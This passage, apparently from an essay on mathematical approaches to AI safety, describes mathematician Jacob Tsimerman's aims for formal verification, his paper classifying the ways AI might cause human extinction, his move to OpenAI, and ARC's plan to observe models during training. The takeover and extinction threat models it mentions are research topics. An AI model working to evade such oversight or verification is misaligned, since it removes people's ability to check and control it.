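Tsimerman, who made his case for mathematics in *Time* on November 30, has broader aims than ARC or the physicists. According to Cohen's (2026) *Wall Street Journal* profile, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, he wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress, understand its decisions and make sure that it doesn't cause human extinction. He had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone and stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI.

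These are aims for a field of research, so nobody can test them as ARC tests an estimate against billions of runs, or as a user could check a predicted tipping point. Formal verification would give stronger guarantees than ARC's heuristic arguments if it worked. But it would have to overcome the heavy computation that proofs require, which Gross and colleagues measured on a network with only 8,320 weights.

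Tsimerman also disagrees with ARC about where to do the work. He took leave from the University of Toronto to join OpenAI because he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). The move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. However, ARC's own plan provides a practical argument for working inside a lab. Winer wants to record structure while a model trains, and only the companies that train the largest models can decide who can observe the training.
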